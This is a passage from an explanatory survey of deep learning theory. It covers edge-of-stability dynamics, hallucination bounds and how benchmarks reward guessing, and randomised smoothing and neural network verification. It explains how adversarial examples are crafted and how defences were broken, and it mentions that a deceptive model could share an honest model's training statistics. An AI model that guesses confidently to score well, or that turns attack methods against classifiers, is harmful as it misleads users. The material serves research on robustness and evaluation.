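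In a real network, several directions can swing simultaneously and the exact path is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe the average path. Swings to the left and right cancel out on average, but their squares do not, and these squares add a constant push towards flatter ground. If only one direction is swinging, the average path of the weights w is

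dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to all the weights, ∇S is the slope of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at the boundary:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

The angle brackets measure how much the sharpness would rise if the weights simply moved downhill. In the toy example σ² is 4, which corresponds to the swing of 2 at which y stops growing. At that point the toy example has no other direction that reduces the loss without increasing the sharpness, but a real network has many.

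Cohen and colleagues computed this average path, the central flow, for several kinds of network. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, gradient descent stayed close to the predicted path, while a calculation that ignored the swings drifted away from it. The predicted size of the swings also matched the measured size. This is the best support for the claim that a mechanics of learning is possible, because predicting where all the weights of a working network will go is a demanding test.

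The derivation is informal, however, and covers only training that uses all the data at every step. It also assumes that sharpness tends to rise. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that for this to happen, the sharpness must start below the level at which it would stabilise, and the learning rate must leave it room to increase. Simon and colleagues still list the cause of the rise as an open problem for realistic networks.

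### Physics, biology and psychology

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a network has learned to do, which neither example reveals. Its researchers look inside trained networks for features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent something, and circuits, which are groups of connected parts that compute with those features. Simon and colleagues liken their own field to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, goals and personality to psychology. They do not expect their field to replace the other two. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, so a theory made of formulas is poorly suited to finding the part of a network that recognises a cat.

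They think theory can help interpretability in two ways. First, it can test the field's working assumptions, for example that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of internal activity, that each feature sits in a particular part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any given input. Researchers rely on these assumptions without knowing exactly when they hold. Second, theory can explain how mechanisms form during training. Interpretability also gives theorists specific findings to explain. For instance, after researchers found that small networks trained on clock arithmetic represent numbers as waves, theorists built mathematical models of how such representations arise.

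The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is another attempt to connect the two levels. It deals with models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function, such as the linear network above. For s = 4, the weights (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) all fit perfectly. The best solutions form a curve, so standard statistical results that assume a single best point do not apply. Researchers in developmental interpretability use the theory to describe training as a sequence of sudden transitions that depend on the geometry of the loss landscape.

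Simon and colleagues regard this as the same project with different tools. The theory is Bayesian, meaning it describes how probability is spread over all possible weights as data accumulate. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights, so a theorem about the Bayesian case does not automatically apply to it.

### Decades of effort, and the distance from large models

Many people doubt that any of this will amount to a theory of deep learning. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical post on LessWrong, describes pessimism among AI developers, academics and most of the independent AI safety community.

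One reason critics doubt the proposal is that capable researchers have already tried for decades to develop such a theory. Simon and colleagues answer that networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, that people from physics and neuroscience have joined the field, and that established sciences also took decades to develop. Research on the edge of stability supports their answer. Experimenters described the phenomenon clearly in 2021, a general explanation followed in 2022, and by 2024 theorists could predict whole training paths. Deep linear networks are a less encouraging precedent. More than twelve years after Saxe and colleagues' solution, theorists have solved only special cases of networks that are non-linear in both their weights and their inputs, and they have no common framework for such networks. This record shows that theory can make progress,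 but it does not suggest that a complete theory is close.

Another objection is that theorists understand only objects far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues concede that understanding the whole model will take a long time, and hope for useful "local theories" of its parts in the meantime. Until recently, it was unclear whether the edge of stability was such a part, because language models train on small random batches and usually with Adam. For Adam, the boundary applies to a rescaled curvature and is higher. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a formula in which a momentum of 0.9, a common setting, raises the boundary from 2/η to 38/η.

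Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined over 3,000 saved checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of language models with up to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the real loss with its local quadratic approximation, the many-dimensional version of the bowl, and simulated further training at learning rates around the real one. If the simulation explodes at a rate only slightly above the real one, the model is at the edge of stability. In one example the simulation was stable at the real rate and exploded at 1.2 times that rate.

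Cai and colleagues found the edge in many runs but not everywhere. It was largely absent with a batch size of 256 but present for much of training with batch sizes of 512 and 1,024. It could also disappear when the learning rate fell, as the rate normally does towards the end of training. They found a second reason that the approximation fails. The landscape always curved slightly downwards in some directions, like a saddle, and in those directions the simulated weights grow without limit at any learning rate. They had to correct for this before they could look for the edge.

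Larger models show at least the rise in sharpness. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, a related measure of curvature fell quickly at first and then increased throughout the rest of training. So the phenomenon extends to language models, with exceptions. But nobody has yet extended the central flow, the theory that turned the observation into a prediction, to training on random batches in general.

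### Practical use

*Quick Paper Review* finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case for a useful one. Its author objects that learning mechanics has mostly explained what experimenters already knew. The exception is hyperparameter scaling, such as μP, but the author thinks engineers could also have derived this from experiments or toy models. Deep learning engineers told the author that academic work of this kind had not helped them with language models.

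Simon gave a different picture on the Imbue podcast, saying that large companies have whole teams studying how each hyperparameter should change with scale, and that μP in various forms is now part of how people think about building larger models. He is not neutral, since Imbue, an AI company, funds his research, but the openly documented language models that use variants of μP support his claim about it. Simon and colleagues also list newer training methods and techniques for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data as products of theory, though the full list is still short for such a large field.

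The post's author adds in the comments that toy models of superposition, which show how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, have been more productive than all of deep learning theory. They used far simpler mathematics and led to the sparse autoencoders that at least one leading company uses in production. This is a good argument against elaborate theorems but a weaker one against Simon and colleagues, who also recommend simple solvable models and advise newcomers that insight matters more than technical difficulty.

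### A theory of data

Other sceptics think that theorists are studying the wrong thing, because what a network learns depends mainly on its data. One commenter on the review argues that sophisticated theory has explained little about the leading models, and that this is evidence for the view. The commenter points out that writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive that similarity from the loss functions of the three tasks. The review's author replies that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that theories of generalisation must take the data into account. A rock learns nothing from any amount of text, so the learning method matters too.

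Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary, and the linear network shows why. The data determine the strength of each component, and the layers make the order in which the network learns the components depend on those strengths. But the calculation takes the strengths as given. For natural language, the closest thing to a measured equivalent is the set of statistics from which Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a scaling exponent. The proposal lists a theory of natural data among its ten open problems, so Simon and colleagues largely agree with their critics on this objection.

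### Auditing a particular model

People who worry about AI mostly want to know how a model will behave, such as whether it will follow instructions or deceive its users. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of training is too low-level to answer such questions by itself, and rely on interpretability to connect it to behavior. The reviewer considers this a much smaller ambition than their paper's title implies. The reviewer also points out that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it cannot be a rigorous tool for auditing that network.

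An honest model and a deceptive one could have the same sharpness, loss and scaling exponents, so the argument that theory will make AI safer is indirect. Simon and colleagues hope that theory will identify the quantities regulators need to describe these systems, and that it will put interpretability on firmer foundations. The second would require a precise definition of a feature, which they list as an open problem. For now, auditors have to rely on behavioural tests and on interpretability methods whose assumptions nobody has yet derived from a theory of training. Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do, which bears mainly on funding.

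## Hallucination theorems: what limit results say about language models

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent but false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each made up a different title and none gave the right year. Theorists have proved limits on how far anyone can eliminate such errors, in papers with words like "must" and "inevitable" in their titles. But every such theorem has premises, and engineers can avoid the limit by building a system that doesn't meet them.

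### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to the statements a model generates in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They group all the statements the model produces with the same probability, say one in a million each. If the group has 1,000 members, the model produces one of them 0.1 per cent of the time. The model is calibrated if real text also contains a member of this group 0.1 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other group. Individual members can be much more or less common in real text than in the model's output.

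Calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated. A model that generates every plausible statement equally often is also calibrated, although most of its statements would be false.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, tends to produce calibration. If the model gives some group of statements too little total probability, raising the probability of the whole group slightly and lowering the rest to compensate would reduce the loss, so training will make that correction if the model is flexible enough. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training with reinforcement learning.

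### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as sums, follow from rules, but others, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary. A model can only guess an arbitrary fact that its training text does not state. The error rate of a calibrated model therefore depends on how often real text states arbitrary facts that were missing from the training data.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance that the next example will state a new fact, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the data. The reason is that if any one of the examples had arrived after all the others, its fact would have been new if and only if no other example stated it.

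A fact that makes up a fraction q of all examples has probability q(1 − q)ⁿ of being absent from n examples and then appearing in the next one. Its expected contribution to the share of the n examples whose fact appears only once is q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Summed over all facts, the two quantities differ by at most 1/n.

A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as real text does. It cannot tell which of them are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with 99 per cent confidence:

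hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is how much probability would have to move to make the model calibrated. The third term is tiny for facts like lunches, because a person eats one lunch a day but could have eaten thousands of different lunches. The last term accounts for random variation in the sample.

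The proof assumes that the training data contain no false statements, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Because the result holds even for error-free data, cleaning the data cannot remove these hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot be much higher in general, because a calibrated model that memorises the facts in its training data, and otherwise picks unseen statements at random, hallucinates at about the once-seen rate.

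### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They use a reduction, a proof that one task is at least as hard as another, to show that generating valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| members. Imagine a test in which half of the items come from real text and are valid, while the other half are falsehoods picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It answers "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "invalid" otherwise. Each kind of mistake on the test implies mistakes in generation:

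- **Accepting a falsehood.** The model generates this falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, but the falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. It therefore counts at least twice as much in generation as on the test.
- **Rejecting valid statements.** Suppose the model rejects valid statements that make up 20 per cent of real text, and hence 10 per cent of the test. A calibrated model generates statements from below the threshold about 20 per cent of the time as well. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are false.

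Adding up the two cases gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ compares how often real text and the model's own output score above the threshold. It is zero for a calibrated model.

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and a fifth of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20 per cent of new birthday statements will concern someone whose birthday is not in the data. A model can memorise the birthdays it has seen, but for the others it can only guess whether a date is valid, and half of those guesses will be wrong. Its error rate on the test is then about 10 per cent, so a calibrated model states a false birthday about 20 per cent of the time.

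The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and the bound becomes

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

With 100 million statements, the corrections are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.0 per cent of the time. A simple calibrated model can keep its error rate to 20.1 per cent, so the bound is nearly tight. With a million statements, the bound falls to 7.7 per cent. These rates assume that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. A model whose users ask mainly about celebrities would make fewer errors.

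### Which errors the theorem explains

The once-seen share is close to zero for country capitals, and models rarely get those wrong. It should also be low for books and articles, since authors and libraries list them in many places. Yet false references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. In 2023 a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that a chatbot had invented. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many references.

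The general reduction covers errors caused by a poor model. Older language models, for example, predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. If both cases are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3, which processes text as tokens instead of letters, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and found the single D. A better model can therefore fix this kind of error. For references, however, the reduction is of little practical help, because computing the bound requires knowing how well the best available model can classify them, which is about as hard to find out as the error rate itself.

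*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines truth only by the source of the documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one. The definition does little harm for facts such as birthdays, but it would work poorly for a model that proves new theorems. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala exclude facts that follow from rules.

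Experiments have supported the theorem where it applies. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts seen only once in training and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the data. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as the bound allows.

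### Ways around the bound

Neither of Kalai's papers concludes that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would be badly calibrated, because real text contains many statements that the program never produces.

To see the trade-off in the birthday example, suppose the model says "I don't know" for everyone whose birthday it has not seen. Its answers always score above the threshold, but the model assigns zero probability to the 20 per cent of real statements that concern unseen birthdays. This makes δ 20 percentage points, and the lower bound on the error rate drops to zero.

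A calibrated model can hallucinate even if it is able to abstain, because it outputs "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and people seldom write about birthdays they don't know. Developers need further training, called post-training, to make it abstain more often. This makes the model miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because it no longer imitates real text, but any confidence it states in its answers can still be accurate.

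Letting a model look facts up removes a different assumption, that it has no access to the missing information. Even a database built only from the training data could prevent false references. But a search can fail, some birthdays are not listed anywhere, and a search engine does not help a model count letters.

### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion using computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot calculate. They assume that a computable function gives the right answer to every question, and they count any model answer that differs from it as a hallucination.

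The proof uses diagonalisation. It puts all language models in one numbered list and all questions in another, then defines the right answers so that every model fails. The right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 7, for example, is wrong on question 7 and every later question. Every other model also fails from its own number onwards, whatever its design or training data.

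This notion of error is much broader than Kalai and Vempala's. It includes every miscalculation and every failure to solve a problem that would take too long. "I don't know" also counts as an error because it is not the right answer, so a pocket calculator hallucinates if it displays an error message for numbers with more than 100 digits. The definition therefore rules out the remedy that Kalai and colleagues recommend, which is for models to say when they don't know.

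The theorem is also a worst-case result, since its proof constructs the right answers so that the models fail. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which a single set of right answers makes every model fail on infinitely many questions, but argues that this need not worry practitioners. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly any user would notice.

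*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models cannot fully correct themselves and so need external help, such as document search and human oversight. But a language model with a fixed database attached is still a computer program, so it would be in the list and fail like the others. The better argument for document search is that it has reduced hallucinations in experiments.

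### What an engineer can do with a limit

Kalai and Vempala's bound is more useful to developers of language models than the computability theorem. It contains a quantity that varies between kinds of facts, so it indicates where a pretrained model will be least reliable. It rules out some plausible remedies, such as removing every error from the training data. It also identifies a premise that developers can drop with little loss, since users want true answers more than a faithful imitation of the internet. The computability theorem has no quantity that varies between kinds of facts. The only premise engineers could realistically drop is that one system must answer every possible question correctly, and few of them were planning to build such a system.

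Kalai and colleagues describe another family of limit results, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. These show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The developer of a medical assistant might be content with a narrower range if it avoided invalid statements.

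Even the more useful bound is hard to apply precisely. Measuring the once-seen share requires recognising when two differently worded documents state the same fact. Kalai and Vempala concede that their form of calibration is too hard to compute for many models, because it concerns meanings rather than words. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a pattern of errors than for forecasting a model's error rate.

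### Tests that reward guessing

Models still hallucinate after extensive post-training, even though they could abstain. The second half of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

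Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers out of ten, and under its instructions an honest but unhelpful answer could get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 difficult questions, also measures whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. But a model could get a perfect score on that measure by answering every question wrongly and stating zero confidence.

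The remedy they propose is to penalise errors, as some school examinations do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability q expects to score

q − (1 − q)L

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, answering pays if the model is more than 50 per cent confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. They also want the question itself to state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when errors are costly.

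Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the argument on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the revised version of their paper published in *Nature*. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy alone, but deducting a tenth of a point per error would reverse the ranking. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2.

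They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives percentages of all questions; those for wrong answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
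| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so developers who want to rank high on accuracy have a reason not to use it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that it causes hallucinations, because the experiment did not involve training models under different scoring rules. Stating the rules was also not enough to correct the models' behaviour. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative average scores without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

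### Whether developers changed course

Some developers now report more than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but attaches no numbers to the ranking. In contrast, Google's announcement of Gemini 3, which Kalai and colleagues also cite, presents plain accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline result.

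It is difficult to credit the theorems with any of these changes. Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web post that accompanied the preprint, reported significantly fewer hallucinations for GPT-5. That improvement therefore came before the paper was public, although three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI and may have influenced the company earlier.

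Later figures suggest the problem persisted there. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The hallucination rate must be a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, since the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent. The rate was 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The most likely reason for such large differences is that the companies train their models differently after pretraining, when the lower bound no longer applies.

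## Robustness certificates and private training: guarantees obtained by adding noise

Most guarantees that theorists compute from training data are loose, or apply only to a compressed copy of the model. Two other kinds of theorem give useful numbers for large networks. One guarantees that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer, and the other limits how much any single piece of training data can influence the finished model. Both can rely on adding random noise, which reduces accuracy.

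### Inputs designed to cause mistakes

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. For example, an altered photograph of a frog looks the same to a person, but the network labels it a truck. Attackers find such changes using gradients, which are also used to train networks. They calculate how the loss depends on each value in the image, rather than on each weight, and then change every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

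The attack works because tiny changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. Changing every number by 0.003 in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 1.2, because the changes mostly cancel. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to its weight, the score rises by about 450. Real networks are nonlinear, but they often behave roughly linearly under changes this small.

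Researchers proposed many defences against adversarial examples and tested them against known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). In a single 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences only obscured the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial examples. The most successful defence at the time, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data, but even if one attack on the trained model fails, another might still succeed. There are too many possible changes to an input to try them all, so only a proof can rule out a successful attack.

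### The smoothing theorem

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a more stable classifier g. To label an image x, g adds random noise to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ that the engineer chooses. Because the noise is much larger than an attacker's change to the image, that change tends to have little effect on the label.

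Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common label, say "frog", to a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the same probability for the runner-up. The size of a change is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns "frog" for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99 per cent of values are below 2.33.

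The proof looks for the worst classifier f that is consistent with the known probabilities:

1. A change of length r moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by r. We know how often f answers "frog" in the original cloud, but not where.
2. In the worst case, f answers "frog" in exactly the places that the move makes rarest. How much rarer a place becomes depends only on its position along the direction of the move. The worst f therefore answers "frog" everywhere behind a flat boundary and never in front of it.
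3. For the region behind the boundary to contain a share pA of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of the centre. The move brings the centre closer to the boundary by r, and the share of "frog" falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
4. By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ) at most.
5. "Frog" stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ. Solving for r gives the formula.

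The proof holds for any classifier f, including a network of any size or design. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about f, because for every change to the input larger than this radius, there is a classifier with the same pA and pB for which g's output changes.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. This is enough to cover changing a single value from 0 to 1. But spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it allows a change of only 0.003 per value, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

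Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and derived a lower limit for pA from the label counts. A developer similarly uses a held-out test to put an upper limit on a model's true error rate. Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1 per cent risk of a wrong certificate. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because the lower limit for pA is only 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

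### What certificates cost

On ImageNet, certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but in 12 per cent of cases the program gave no answer because the result was too close.

Noise also destroys information that f uses. The smoothed classifier labelled 67 per cent of the ImageNet test images correctly with σ = 0.25, but only 44 per cent with σ = 1. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1 and 12 per cent at 3.

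Later researchers improved these figures mainly by improving f. One effective method uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested this method with existing networks and certified 64.4 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

Sun and colleagues also tried to avoid using one noise level for every image. On CIFAR-10, a σ of 0.25 certified 57 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at 1, while a σ of 1 certified 32 per cent at 0.5 and 19 per cent at 1. Their method adds a second smoothed network that picks σ for each image. An attacker could try to change this choice, so it needs a certificate as well, and the final guarantee holds within the smaller of the two certified radii. The method beat earlier ways of adapting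 the noise at most radii, but on ImageNet a well-chosen fixed level still did better.

Another approach needs no noise. If a network's score never changes by more than the length of the change to its input, then an image whose score is 0.5 away from the point where the label flips has a certified radius of 0.5. Such a limit is hard to prove without overstating it. Ten layers that each at most double distances give a combined limit of 1,024, even if the network as a whole stretches distances far less. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any lengths, so the combined limit stays at 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of such designs and point out that a certificate requires only a single run of the network. The certificate also holds with certainty. Hu and colleagues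 scaled their design to 2 billion weights, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is less than half that of smoothing.

| ImageNet certified accuracy, per cent | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | – | 49 | 37 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, fixed noise | – | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| Smoothing with adapted noise, Sun and colleagues | – | 60.6 | 48.0 |
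| Length-preserving layers, Hu and colleagues | 41.2 | – | 22.4 |

Some published figures are much higher. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 29 per cent for the best earlier method in its comparison, at a radius of 3 (the sum of the absolute changes to all the values). But it calculates the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network instead of sampling the network itself. Such a figure is a guarantee about the real network only if a proof also limits the approximation error.

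### Verifying a network directly

Smoothing replaces the original classifier with a new one, whereas neural network verification tries to prove that the original network meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do. A typical specification requires the network to give an image the same label after any change of at most 1/255 to each pixel value.

The leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. As a small example, suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two neurons. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. Bound propagation works out the range of each neuron in turn. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is valid but loose, because the two neurons are never active together and the real maximum is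 1. Branch and bound then splits the problem at x = 0. In each half one neuron is always zero, so the bounds give the correct maximum of 1. With a thousand neurons there could be as many as 2 to the power of 1,000 cases, so a verifier must work with very few splits.

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 programs competed in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

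The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 properties posed for it, but some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers are harder to verify, and the competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. The winner proved 123 of their 200 properties, after the proposers had removed the easiest. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs of all 200. But the proposers had also removed images with known adversarial examples, so this set is unlikely to expose a program that wrongly declares a network safe.

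Even the best verifier can fail to reach an answer on networks trained to be provably robust. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The two most robustly trained of these networks also lose a lot of accuracy. The better one labelled only 57 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35.5 per cent when every value in an image could change by up to 8/255.

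Verifiers are software and can have bugs. In the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved problems, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check yet for a claim of safety. One of their longer-term goals is to make verifiers supply proofs that another program can check.

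### Which changes matter

All of these certificates require someone to decide beforehand which changes should not affect the answer. Researchers usually define these changes by distance, because they can calculate with it, but distance is a poor guide to what matters in an image. Making every value in a colour photograph 0.01 brighter is hardly noticeable, but this change has a length of 3.9, more than three times the certified radius of 1.16 in the example above. A faint spot of 30 pixels on a medical scan, each 0.2 brighter than its surroundings, has a length of only 1.1. A classifier with that certificate would have to give the same answer with and without the spot, even if the spot was a tumour.

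*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, but someone still has to choose the shape. Several VNN-COMP problems are meant to represent realistic changes. In one set, about the movement of a robot's camera, the winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, about road signs, nobody proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36.

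Text is harder still, because "the same meaning" has no exact definition. In one set of problems, a small classifier has to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The creators of the problems generated rephrasings of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Three verifiers settled all or nearly all of the 1,080 cases. But a new rephrasing may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the much larger network that converts sentences into numbers.

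Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, take five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and recommend turns to prevent collisions. Three verifiers settled all 186 problems about these networks within two minutes each, though some originally took days. Specifications for proofs about whole software or physical systems are harder to write, because the specification must also describe the system's surroundings.

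### Differential privacy

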